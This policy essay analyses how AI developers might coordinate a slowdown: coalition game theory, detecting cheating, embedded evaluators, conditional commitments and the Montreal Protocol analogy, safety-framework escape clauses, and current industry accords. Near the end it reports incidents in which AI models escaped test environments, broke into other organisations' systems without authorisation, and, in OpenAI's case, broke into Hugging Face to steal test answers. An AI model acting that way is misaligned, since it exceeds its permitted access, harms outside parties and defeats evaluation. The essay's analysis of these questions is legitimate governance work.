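Suppose a leader values winning at 1 and losing at 0, racing alone triples its odds of winning, and a race it wins has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe. If the leader has an even chance of winning when both sides behave alike, it pauses only if a catastrophe is at least 2.3 times as bad as winning is good. If it has an 80% chance, it pauses if a catastrophe is at least a third as bad as winning is good. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have overtaken one another several times in a year, so none of them can feel that it has an 80% chance.

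The terms of an agreement can reduce the temptation to leave. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests comparing possible agreements by how much each would improve the first defector's chance of winning. By that standard, a pause that leaves members with idle data centres and half-trained models is fragile, because the first member to resume can advance very fast.

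### Detecting cheating

A member that wants out can secretly break the agreement instead of openly leaving. Barrett argues that compliance with treaties is easier to secure than participation, because the worst a cheat can do is behave like a non-member. A punishment that keeps countries from leaving will therefore also keep them from cheating, but only if the other parties notice the cheating. A developer can train a model and use it internally for months before anyone outside sees it, while its competitors are still holding back.

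In the four-developer game, suppose that secret work gives a cheating developer a payoff of 1 a month until the others find out and the agreement collapses. Staying is worth 3. Cheating is then worth more than staying if it goes unnoticed for more than three months.

Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* analyses the delay between cheating and detection. A firm sees its rival's progress only when the rival deploys a model, L months after developing it. If one firm cheats by moving at full speed while the other keeps to the safe pace, a fraction g of full speed, the cheat gains a lead of L(1 − g) before the other can respond. If the safe pace is half of full speed and models stay internal for six months, the lead is three months of full-speed progress, which the other firm may never recover. In the middle range of danger, where both racing and pacing are stable, pacing survives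 only if L is below some limit. That limit rises as racing becomes more dangerous. With the values from the paper's example and a constant rate of disaster, the limit is seven times as long at a rate of 0.9 as at 0.6. Above the middle range, firms can sustain pacing however long the delay.

Faster detection doesn't always help. *Racing to Ruin* assumes that a firm that stops can't restart, and that each firm suspects its rival will never stop. If firms are slow to detect that a rival has stopped, a firm that stops can't expect its rival to follow in time, and both may race until disaster strikes. If detection is faster, each firm would rather stop second, because it loses little by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped. At moderate levels of trust, better monitoring can therefore make an agreement to stop early impossible, then make it possible again once detection is fast enough.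 A coalition can avoid this problem by having all its members stop on the same date.

Monitoring also has to improve as a pause goes on. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two countries that keep adding chips. After two years, a follower that secretly restarted would need less than six months to catch up, compared with 12 months at the start, so the other country would have less time to respond. Deterring a restart therefore requires increasing inspection, and in the paper's example its cost exceeds the benefit of the agreement after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 32 months, while doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the first day. Companies that pause training but keep building data centres would face the same problem.

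A small coalition has an advantage because its members can monitor three competitors more easily than thirty. But *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) points out that each deal still requires two labs to agree on what they will share, write a contract without giving away secrets before they sign, and set up a way to check on each other.

False alarms are a danger too, particularly if one violation ends the agreement for everybody. Suppose each of four honest members has a 2% chance of being wrongly accused by inspectors each month. The chance of at least one false accusation within a year is 1 − 0.98⁴⁸, or 62%. Members would need a way to investigate an accusation before they resumed the work they had agreed to restrict.

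### Embedded evaluators

Amodei wants to address hidden progress through the outside evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September to let into their offices. These evaluators would have constant access, of the same kind as employees, so that they could check whether the company keeps its commitments and report incidents. They would examine the training process as well as finished models. An evaluator who can see a training run when it starts cuts the delay L from months to perhaps days, and Fudenberg and Koh give this as a use for their result.

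Amodei suggested METR as the evaluator, and METR has also worked with Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on trial risk assessments. Those were separate projects that did not place evaluators permanently at any of the companies. METR's list of partners doesn't include SpaceXAI, whose head endorsed a slower pace along with the other three. If a slowdown needs four or more companies, having evaluators at two is not enough, because Anthropic and OpenAI would still have to guess what Google and Meta were doing.

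In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects that the evaluators would have no legal force. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replies that the government requires banks to have those supervisors, and that banks listen to them because they may face large fines if they don't. Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. Karpf argues that evaluators who earn a fifth of that will eventually apply for a job at the company they are evaluating, and that if they earn as much as its staff, the money will come from its investors. Karpf compares them to Arthur Andersen, the auditor that failed to stop the fraud at Enron, and quotes the writer SE Gyges, who says that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it.

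The lack of legal force matters less in a self-enforcing agreement than Karpf suggests. The penalty for cheating is that the other members resume the work they had paused, so the evaluators only have to tell those members the truth. Anthropic could throw its evaluators out, but the others would notice and judge for themselves whether it was cheating. The point about money is harder to answer. An evaluator who hopes to be hired may give the company the benefit of the doubt, and nobody outside would know. METR says that AI companies have given it free access to their models, which it needs for its work and which they could presumably withdraw. Members could pay into a common fund and rotate evaluators between companies, but a law would be more reliable. Amodei also wants governments to make other frontier companies accept evaluators.

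Evaluators depend on what employees tell them, and a dispute at OpenAI has raised doubts about how freely employees can talk. On 9 October 2026, the company announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, the company said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information. It denied that the firings were related to safety concerns or speaking out.

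The three reject this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how Korbak communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right without knowing what the researchers passed on. Either way, an employee who notices an undeclared training run now has a reason to hesitate to tell an evaluator. Members of a coalition would have to agree in advance on what staff may tell evaluators without asking permission, and treat punishing staff for those disclosures as a separate violation.

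## Promises that depend on what others do

In the all-or-nothing game, no developer wants to stop first, because the others may not follow. A developer can reduce that risk by making a *conditional commitment*, a promise to restrain itself if, or for as long as, named others do the same. It can sign early without having to stop right away.

Suppose company A promises to pause if company B pauses, and B promises to pause if A pauses. Both can carry on forever without breaking their word, because neither condition is ever met. Each promise therefore has to depend on whether the other company has signed, rather than on whether it has paused. If A and B each sign a promise to pause on 1 March provided that the other has signed the same text by then, both must pause that day.

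### What the promise has to settle

The parties have to decide which developers must match their restraint. For a three-month slowdown, the list should include every developer less than three months behind. Adding anyone else gives a veto to a company whose restraint isn't needed. Lists also go out of date quickly. One based on the four September endorsers would have left out Meta. A rule such as "every developer within ten points of the leader on an agreed index" would stay current, though companies would argue about the index.

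Conditional promises also have to define what counts as matching. Leicht (2026) complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that no one knows what pacing means or how to carry it out. In Alexander's dialogue *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, the supporter of a pause proposes that the United States and China both slow the training of new models while existing ones keep running. Customers would hardly notice, but developers also use running models to do research, so a company could match the terms of this pause while its AI went on finding better training methods.

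Someone has to judge whether the condition has been met, and some conditions are much harder to judge than others. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) examines a scheme in which a company must convince outside auditors that a model is safe, and must halt development if it fails. Westover objects that nobody yet knows how to make a convincing case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. The auditors would be improvising, under heavy pressure to let the company continue. In a conditional commitment, their opinion of one company's model would also decide what its rivals had to do. Inspectors can more easily check how many chips a company is using for training, or when a run began.

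In the six-developer game, where each of k members gets 2k − 5 and each outsider gets 2k, the coalition stalls at three. Suppose instead that no developer has to restrain itself until all six have signed. A developer that refuses then gets 0, because the agreement never takes effect, and one that signs gets 7 once the others have signed too. All six therefore have a reason to sign. The agreement must still settle what happens if a member stops complying.

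The threshold must still apply after the agreement takes effect. If the other five developers would carry on without it, a developer that leaves gets 10, so it will leave. If the agreement lapses as soon as membership drops below six, a developer that leaves gets 0, so it will stay. But the remaining five would each lose 5 by letting the agreement lapse, and the sixth may bet that they won't do it. Lowering the threshold to four would lead every developer to wait in the hope that four others sign, because the four members would get 3 each and the two outsiders 8 each.

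### The Montreal Protocol

Governments solved a problem of this kind with the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Manufacturers used CFCs in refrigerators and spray cans, and each country could hope that others would pay to replace them.

The protocol was to enter into force on 1 January 1989 if at least eleven parties had ratified it by then and together accounted for at least two-thirds of the world's estimated consumption in 1986. Otherwise, it would start 90 days after they met both conditions. Eleven small countries could have met the first condition while changing almost nothing, so the consumption requirement mattered more. Under the two-thirds rule, a country could block the start alone only if it accounted for more than a third of consumption, whereas a 90% rule would have let any country with more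 than a tenth do so. About thirty parties, with over four-fifths of world consumption, had ratified by the start date.

A threshold based on share of consumption suits CFCs because the damage depends on the total that all countries release. It would work much less well for AI misuse or an AI slowdown. The obvious equivalent of consumption is computing power, and the United States has about 72% of it, according to Epoch AI. American developers would meet a two-thirds threshold on their own, but the Chinese developer Moonshot could still catch up with them within about six months.

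#### The ban on trade with outsiders

A year after the protocol took effect, parties had to stop importing the controlled chemicals from countries that had not joined. They later extended the ban to exports and to products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. As more countries joined, outsiders had fewer partners with whom they could trade these goods.

The six developers can show how such a ban changes the decision to join. Suppose that each member's refusal to trade costs an outsider 1. With k members, an outsider now gets 2k − k = k. If it joins, it gets 2(k + 1) − 5 = 2k − 3, which is more than k whenever k is above 3. Once four developers are in, the fifth and sixth gain by following. A member that left the full group would get 5 instead of 7, so the other five don't have to threaten to give up the whole agreement. (The sum leaves out what members themselves lose by trading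 less.)

With only one or two members, the ban would be too weak to attract anyone else. If it takes effect only once four members have signed, the first signatories don't have to comply until it is strong enough to attract the rest.

Under an exception in the protocol, a country that has not joined counts as matching if the parties' meeting finds that it complies fully with the controls and it has submitted the data to prove it. Parties may then trade with it despite the penalty for outsiders. For AI, a similar exception would cover a developer that can't sign, perhaps because its government forbids it, but is willing to show inspectors that it has stopped.

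Countries had reasons to join besides sanctions. Developing countries with low consumption received ten extra years to comply, and in 1990 the parties agreed to set up a fund to help pay for the change. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Every member of the United Nations has since ratified the treaty.

#### Judging and leaving

Parties report their own production and trade, and a committee of ten of them examines cases of non-compliance. In 1995, Russia announced that it could not meet the following year's deadline for ending production. The other parties restricted its exports of the chemicals and helped pay to close its factories, and none resumed making CFCs in response. Russia ended production in 2000.

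Atmospheric measurements provided an independent check on self-reporting. In 2018, scientists announced that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, although no country had reported producing it. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Atmospheric measurements can't detect a secret training run, so a coalition of developers depends much more on inspectors and on employees who are willing to talk.

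A party may withdraw only after four years under the controls, and then with a year's notice. Notice would be particularly valuable in AI, because a company that resumes training without warning gains a head start while its rivals restart theirs.

The ozone treaty was easier to agree on than a pause in AI would be. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the United States, the largest consumer of CFCs, would gain far more than it spent on cutting them even if it acted alone, and chemical companies could develop substitutes at moderate cost. The United States therefore did not need to wait for other countries. Anthropic would already have paused development if it saw a lone pause the same way.

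### Clauses that lower safeguards

Developers' own safety frameworks contain the opposite kind of condition, in which the developer starts out restrained and a rival's behaviour can release it. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, specifies the safeguards a model needs once it reaches "High" or "Critical" capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, or AI self-improvement. It also sets conditions under which OpenAI may require less.

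| Framework | The condition | What the developer may or must do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Another frontier developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | May reduce the safeguards it requires in that area |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy, version 1 (2023) | Another actor's recklessness is likely to cause an imminent global catastrophe | May loosen its restrictions substantially, in consultation with governments |
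| Anthropic, version 2 (2024) | Another developer passes, or is about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, and this poses a serious risk to the world | May lower its required safeguards, but must acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate |
| Anthropic, version 3 (2026) | Anthropic judges that it leads the field and that the risk of catastrophe is significant | Must delay development |
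| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (2025) | Developers across the field do not adopt similar protocols | May not adopt some of the protocols itself |

Under OpenAI's clause, the company must rigorously confirm that the rival has done this, judge that relaxing its own safeguards would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change publicly. It must also remain more protective than the rival and share information to support that claim.

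The first version of Anthropic's policy, in 2023, released the company from its rules only if a catastrophe was looming, but under the second, in 2024, a careless competitor could be enough. Version 3 removes most of the need for an escape clause because it makes the strictest measures recommendations for the whole industry. It promises to match or exceed competitors' safety efforts, but its promise to delay applies only if Anthropic is in the lead. If Anthropic leads by two weeks and stops, a competitor with no such obligation may overtake it after two weeks, which would end Anthropic's obligation to delay.

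#### The developers' reasons

OpenAI argues that a rival's unprotected model raises the risk to the public and limits how much OpenAI's own safeguards can lower it. Anthropic's reason, as with version 3, is that a careful company may lose its place at the front. It made a similar point in June, when it proposed that developers create a way to slow down or pause if AI began to improve itself faster than society could manage. The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development if society struggles* (2026) reported the company's warning that slowing down alone could make the world less safe overall if less cautious developers kept going.

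OpenAI's reason is sound for misuse, because an attacker who has already downloaded an unprotected model gains little from a second one that is no better. The reason is much weaker for accidents, because a rival's carelessness doesn't make OpenAI's own systems less dangerous. OpenAI's clause applies to misuse and accidents alike, and it also covers self-improvement, where much of the danger is that a developer loses control of its own model.

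#### One holdout and the rest of the field

Suppose that developers A, B, C and D protect their models at levels of 90, 80, 70 and 20 on an invented scale, and that A, B and C all have a clause like OpenAI's. If D releases a dangerous model, each of the others may drop as low as 21. The promise to stay above the rival prevents a downward spiral, since nobody can use the clause to go below D. But the clause still allows even the most careful developer to drop almost to the level of the least careful one in the world.

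The test of added risk may not prevent this. Suppose D's model alone gives attackers a 10% chance of causing a disaster, and each further unprotected model adds half a percentage point because its weaknesses are slightly different. Nine other developers could each correctly say they were adding very little, but together they would raise the risk to 14.5%.

When there are many developers, at least one is likely to trigger the clause. If ten rivals each independently have a 90% chance of keeping strong safeguards, the chance that at least one does not is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. That rival need not have been part of any agreement. Given how Zhipu's GLM-5.2 did in SaferAI's tests, a release that meets the condition may be close or may already have happened. OpenAI decides whether it has, and a company that is losing customers to a less cautious competitor has an incentive to decide that it has.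 If the rival's weights are open, they cannot be recalled, so the condition will stay met.

Developers could limit the damage from the clause while preserving their reason for having it. They could restrict it to misuse, let an outside evaluator decide whether a rival has met the condition, and count the combined effect of all the companies that would relax their safeguards at the same time. The parties to the Montreal Protocol never gave a single outsider the power to release them all from their commitments.

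### Whether to pause first

Companies could also try to start an agreement by stopping before anyone else has promised to. Alexander's essay "Against SURA" (stop unilaterally and raise awareness) prompted a long argument about this idea in the autumn of 2026. According to Alexander, SURA's supporters demand that worried companies stop even if they expect the race to continue without them, that worried employees resign even if they work on alignment, and that worried countries ban or heavily restrict AI progress even if they expect China to race on.

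As Mowshowitz summarises it, Alexander's case against this runs roughly as follows:

1. A global pause would be the best outcome, but it probably won't happen.
2. Much of the chance that things go well therefore lies in futures without a pause, where it helps if the companies building AI take alignment seriously.
3. Some actions make a pause more likely but make those other futures worse. A careful company that stops alone does so.
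4. Stopping alone is bad even for the chances of getting a global pause.
5. People should therefore work for a pause while preparing as well as they can for its absence.

Alexander thinks SURA makes sense only to someone who accepts some combination of further claims: alignment is almost hopeless, at least in a race; racing is wrong in itself; racing uses up valuable time; and resignations help the campaign for a pause.

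Mowshowitz accepts the first two premises and calls them Alexander's best point. He replies that the third is true in general but often false of particular actions. If every careful company and employee left, the futures without a pause would probably be worse, but one more departure wouldn't necessarily make them worse, and a moderate version of SURA may improve them. He also thinks the conclusion holds for the world as a whole but not for every person, since some people can prepare for a race while others only oppose it. He says that people who quit major labs while raising the alarm obviously have an effect.

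#### How much a lone stop has to achieve

The dispute over the third premise is partly about size. Let p be the chance of a global pause if careful companies continue, and G the chance of a good outcome with a pause. Without a pause, the chance of a good outcome is R if the careful companies are still in the race, and R − h if they have left it. Stopping alone is worthwhile if it raises p by more than

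(1 − p)h / (G − R + h).

The table uses invented values, with p at 10% and G at 90%.

| Good outcome without a pause, careful companies racing | Good outcome without a pause, careful companies gone | Chance of a global pause needed to justify stopping |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 28% |
| 50% | 48% | 14% |
| 5% | 4% | 11% |

In the first row, a company that stops alone would have to nearly triple the chance of a global pause, which is a lot to expect from one announcement, so Alexander would be right. In the last row, where alignment in a race is close to hopeless, almost any increase in that chance would justify stopping, which is why Alexander can grant that SURA makes sense to some pessimists. If the fourth premise is true, a lone stop lowers p and isn't justified in any row, so that premise matters more than the space given to it in the debate suggests.

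h depends on what careful companies would do with their lead. Decker, who sides with Alexander and whose post carried an advertisement for the AI company Mechanize, argues that careful companies need some market power as well as a lead to afford precautions such as closer monitoring during training. If competition will force careful companies to behave like the others, h is close to zero.

#### Irving's trial pause

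Irving thinks Alexander chose to attack a weak version of the opposing view, and that Alexander admits this deep in the essay. Irving defends a trial pause. A company such as OpenAI or Anthropic would announce that it has stopped its frontier training runs, and perhaps smaller capability experiments too. It would move the affected staff to alignment and products instead of dismissing them, and would resume training if its pause didn't lead others to pause.

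This makes h much smaller. The company keeps its researchers, its customers and most of its position, and loses at most the time the trial takes. In the table, it moves from the first row to something like the second. A company can also define its own pause around its existing teams and projects, which Irving considers far easier than agreeing on one definition with competitors. It can later bring that definition closer to what others do.

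Alexander prefers a mutual pause. Irving disputes the common assumption that a company would agree to "we will stop if they stop" more readily than to "we will stop". To keep a conditional promise, a company has to decide whether its rivals meet the condition, or would meet it, from ambiguous evidence about their intentions, and companies rarely act on that sort of evidence. For example, Hassabis answered "I think so" about a universal pause, and OpenAI's board would have to decide how much to rely on that answer before it halted a training run.

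The objection applies fully to the informal statements that company heads have made so far, but less to a promise like the Montreal Protocol's, where ratifications are recorded and everyone starts on a fixed date.

A trial pause still leaves some ambiguity, because the company must decide at the end whether anyone has followed. A rival might announce a pause that covers very little, or ask for another month. But by then the company has already paused, and its rivals have had to respond in public to a real pause, whereas under a conditional promise, a company that can't tell what its rivals will do never pauses.

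The trial pause has to last long enough for a rival's board to meet, argue and change its plans, but Anthropic and OpenAI may be only weeks apart, so either could lose first place during a two-month trial. A company that announced the end date in advance would limit its loss, but its rivals would then know exactly how long they had to wait.

#### Buterin's objection and Alexander's reply

Vitalik Buterin argues from the moral principle that people should act in ways that would make the world better if everyone acted that way towards each other, which he says he learned from Alexander's own earlier essays. Alexander once distinguished methods that work better for people who are right, such as honest debate, from methods that work equally well for anyone, such as violence. Buterin puts Plan C, with its sprint for a lead, in the second group. Any company can believe that it is the careful one,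 and they will all race if they all follow the plan.

Buterin traces the plan to a shift in how intellectual circles around San Francisco think, from large coalitions to small ones. A pact among the most careful companies treats everyone else as a competitor to hold off. Those outsiders, including the Chinese open-weight developers with whom Buterin sympathises, have little reason to trust the pact or to slow down.

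Alexander replies, in a passage Pace quotes, that he also favours bargains that benefit everyone, starting with a mutual pause. But he disagrees that people should press the better side to give up if bargaining fails. He compares this to asking Ukraine to surrender because war is evil, or asking one country to scrap its nuclear weapons while its enemies keep theirs.

Pace answers with different comparisons. In one, drug cartels are arming to overthrow the Mexican government, and a second group arms itself to do so first, planning to arrest the cartels and restore democracy. Pace asks whether the government, if it stops the cartels, should then reward the second group or arrest it too.

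The two sets of comparisons differ over whether the better side's project is dangerous in itself. A country that keeps its nuclear weapons may deter an attack simply by having them. An AI developer that stays in the race has to keep building systems it may fail to control, and each additional developer adds another chance of an accident. Its participation is worth that risk only if it reduces the risk from other developers by more than it adds. Alexander's comparisons apply only if it does, and Pace's only if it does not, so neither set can establish which is true.

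#### The same question between countries

On 6 December, Amodei took a position on the third of SURA's demands, writing that the American industry should not pause unless China did too, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026). He put the chances of China joining a global pause at "very low" but thought it worth trying. He thought it more realistic that democracies would restrain themselves and constrain China through security and export measures, while China limited its own development because AI threatens the Communist Party's rule. According to Betz's *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (2026), he would support only a verifiable pause.

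Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both the US and China. If they are right, neither government needs much inducement. Each mainly needs to believe that the other will stop. Amodei's low estimate could help keep both racing if both governments share it.

Lifland favours pausing first and then negotiating, which would give China a reason to believe the United States. This amounts to Irving's trial, run by a country instead of a company. The United States has more room for such a trial than any single company, because its lead over China is longer than any American developer's lead over the next. An American pause would also require every leading American developer to stop at the same time, including Meta and others that have promised much less than Anthropic.

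## Developers outside the existing commitments

Meta has promised less than Anthropic, but it has signed two sets of safety commitments and refused a third. Most developers near the frontier have a similarly mixed record, so a company can belong to one coalition while refusing to join another.

Four commitments cover most of these companies. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments had organised. Four more joined later. That December, seventeen Chinese companies signed the AI Safety Commitments of China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance. In July 2025, the European Commission published a Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six American companies signed the White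 House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI, so the Accord covers today's models.

| Developer | Seoul | Chinese commitments | EU Code | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | – | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | – | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | – | Yes | Yes |
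| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | Yes | – | Safety chapter only | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | – | Refused | Yes |
| Nvidia | Joined later | – | No | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | – | Yes | Attended, did not sign |
| Amazon | Yes | – | Yes | Attended, did not sign |
| Mistral (France) | Yes | – | Yes | – |
| Zhipu (China) | Yes | Yes | No | – |
| MiniMax (China) | Joined later | Unconfirmed | No | – |
| DeepSeek (China) | No | Yes | No | – |
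| Alibaba (China) | No | Yes | No | – |
| Moonshot (China) | No | Unconfirmed | No | – |

The EU column follows the Commission's list of August 2025. A dash marks a national commitment by another country's companies.

All six companies that signed the Accord had already signed the Seoul commitments, so the Accord added no new companies. Nvidia mainly sells chips, but it is on the list because it also trains and publishes its own models.

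xAI's partial signature of the EU Code costs less than it might seem. The Code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and xAI signed the last, which is the one that bears on restraint. Meta rejected all three, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the AI Act itself.

### What signatories have to do

The Seoul commitments and the EU Code come closest of the four to limiting capabilities. Under the Seoul text, a company assesses the severe risks of its models, sets thresholds beyond which it would consider a risk intolerable, and explains how it will stay below them. It also promises not to develop or deploy a model if no safeguard can keep it below the thresholds.

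Each company sets its own thresholds, though, and decides for itself whether a model has crossed one. Suppose two developers each gain 10 points a month on the scale used earlier, and one sets its threshold at 150 and the other at 200. If neither finds adequate safeguards, both keep the same promise, but the second carries on five months longer.

OpenAI's framework lets the company lower its safeguards if its rivals are careless, but the Seoul text makes no such exception. OpenAI could reconcile the two by moving its threshold for intolerable risk, which the Seoul text does not prohibit.

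The EU Code's safety chapter applies only to the most capable models. A signatory sets its own limit in advance on the risk it will accept from mass-casualty weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and large-scale manipulation, and proceeds with a model only if the risk stays within that limit. It must report its reasoning to the EU's AI Office.

The Chinese commitments are closer to a list of good practice. Signatories set up safety teams, test models for dangerous behaviour before release, protect their data and infrastructure, disclose their safety measures and fund safety research. They don't have to define an intolerable risk or say what they would do if they met one.

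The Accord is much shorter. AFP's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026) put it at under 400 words, with four substantive points. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes them as layers:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking other systems in unintended ways.
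2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls as well.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

The Accord sets up supervision of safeguards but leaves their strength to each company, so a developer with weak controls that work as designed could pass its audit. It also lacks the promise in the Seoul commitments to hold back a model that no safeguard can make safe. It does add an outside auditor and a board committee, both worth having.

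| Commitment | Limits capabilities? | Requires safeguards? | Requires disclosure? | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul | Only above a threshold the company sets | Yes, of the company's choosing | Yes, a public safety framework | None |
| Chinese commitments | No | Yes, mainly testing and security | Yes, of safety measures | None |
| EU Code | Only above a risk limit the company sets | Yes | Yes, mainly to the AI Office | None in the Code, but fines under the AI Act |
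| White House Accord | No | Yes, of the company's choosing | To auditors and the board | None |

The Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the AI Act. The Act also applies to companies that refused to sign the Code, so Meta must still comply with the Act, though not by the Code's method.

Trump told reporters that the Accord was "morally binding". The Accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though it mentions that turning the steps into law may make sense later. People had already objected to relying on voluntary commitments at the time of the Seoul summit. Fortune (2024) recalled an open letter in which participants in the previous summit, at Bletchley Park, argued that experience favoured enforceable rules over voluntary ones.

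#### Dates for the Accord

The Accord originally had no deadlines, but the White House published some on 3 December 2026, after the six companies met the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an outside auditor, and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim" to hold a first meeting of the board committee.

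These dates make the Accord easier to check, because anyone can ask on 1 January whether SpaceXAI has hired an auditor. But the pledges are still voluntary. An auditor hired by 31 December may have no minimum standards to audit against for another month, and it has no deadline for finishing the audit.

### Which missing developers matter

The Accord already has nearly the right members for a slowdown. The five closest American developers have all joined, so by slowing down together they could gain two to six months before a Chinese developer caught up. But the Accord does not slow development, because none of its four points concerns speed.

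Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, reported that Microsoft and Amazon attended the White House meeting but did not sign the Accord. Their attendance makes them holdouts in the full sense, but both signed the Seoul commitments and the EU Code, which are more demanding in some respects. Amazon's absence would not undermine a short slowdown, because Moonshot, DeepSeek or Zhipu would probably catch up before Amazon did.

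The gap is more serious for misuse. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot publish the weights of capable models, and none of them has signed the Seoul commitments or the EU Code, the two documents that require a company to decide in advance which risks it won't accept. DeepSeek and Alibaba have agreed to test their models under the Chinese commitments, but a developer can find that a model helps with cyberattacks and still publish it without breaking those commitments.

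Reflection, the American developer of open-weight models, has not signed the Accord either. Neither have Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines, which did not exist when the sixteen companies met in Seoul.

Some developers are outside the existing commitments because they haven't been allowed to join. On 4 August 2026, the White House met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others about a voluntary scheme for testing models before release. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported that smaller companies were unhappy that the rules were secret. Small developers can't follow rules they aren't allowed to read. The scheme also appears to leave out open-weight models, which most need testing for misuse before release.

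The Accord's membership is best suited to preventing accidents. Three of the six signatories have disclosed incidents of the kind described in its first point. According to Mascellino, Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and got into other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta and OpenAI reported models that reached beyond their test environments. These three companies clearly have something to fix, though disclosing an incident doesn't make them more dangerous than companies that keep quiet.

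### From endorsement to obligation

In the month leading up to the Accord, several company heads had called for something stronger. Developers had been asking the government to step in since July, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a test. Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face contained the break-in days before OpenAI linked the incident to its own testing. Experts told the magazine that no company could credibly slow down alone. Developers wanted neutral, government-backed guidance that held everyone to the same rules at the same time.

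On 12 September, Amodei published a three-step plan. First, developers would admit embedded evaluators. Second, frontier companies in democracies would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. Amodei added that the steps need not happen strictly in that order.

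The first step contained the only commitment, and Anthropic was the only company to make it. Amodei asked governments to require the same of other frontier companies. The second step contained the limits on speed. Anthropic could not carry out that step alone and did not promise to.

Berkowitz reports that Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour after the essay appeared, and that Altman agreed at 12:30 on the need "to pace the frontier". Hassabis wrote at seven that evening that the essay pointed in the right direction but that the details needed working through.

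None of the three posts specified how much to slow down, when to start or on what condition. Hassabis's was the most cautious and probably the most accurate about how much the companies had agreed on. Musk had already supported a slowdown in March 2023, when he signed the open letter calling for a six-month pause on training the most powerful models. He founded xAI the same year.

Late that night, Sacks publicly challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to pace frontier AI development without waiting for the government. This was a fair test of their sincerity about measures a company could take alone, but a less fair one for the second step, which no company can take by itself.

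OpenAI's response dealt with safety more than speed. Altman called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would follow Anthropic, ABC News reported on 16 September. He also said OpenAI did not need a new law or an antitrust exemption before working on safety. In an interview released on the day of the endorsements, he had announced that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. Delaying the share sale may relieve some pressure from investors, but it doesn't stop OpenAI from training models.

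OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were also discussing a joint safety body, according to International Business Times' *AI Giants Saying AI Is Moving Too Fast* (2026), which cited The Information. The body might set common standards and checkpoints that developers would have to pass as their models became more powerful. Shared checkpoints could slow every member without putting any one at a disadvantage. But the report named only these three companies, and Meta and SpaceXAI would have been free to overtake them.

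#### How the Accord replaced pacing

Meta had not endorsed the plan, but it then had a large part in writing the agreement that companies signed. A source told Gold (2026, *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge*) that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, began thinking about a pledge at a White House state dinner for Chinese President Xi Jinping. Zuckerberg then drafted the text, which six companies signed about a week after the dinner and seventeen days after Amodei's essay.

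Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to 'self-police' AI development* gives the Accord's full heading as "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" and quotes a line making every company "responsible for developing its own technology safely". This is nearly the opposite of Amodei's second step, because no company's duties under the Accord depend on what another company does, so none has to slow down if the others do.

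The lack of any such condition probably helps explain why six companies could agree so fast. They didn't have to decide whether a rival was complying, who was ahead, or how much of a lead a company could safely lose. The signatories did agree to meet regularly to develop standards, and they could in principle address these questions at those meetings.

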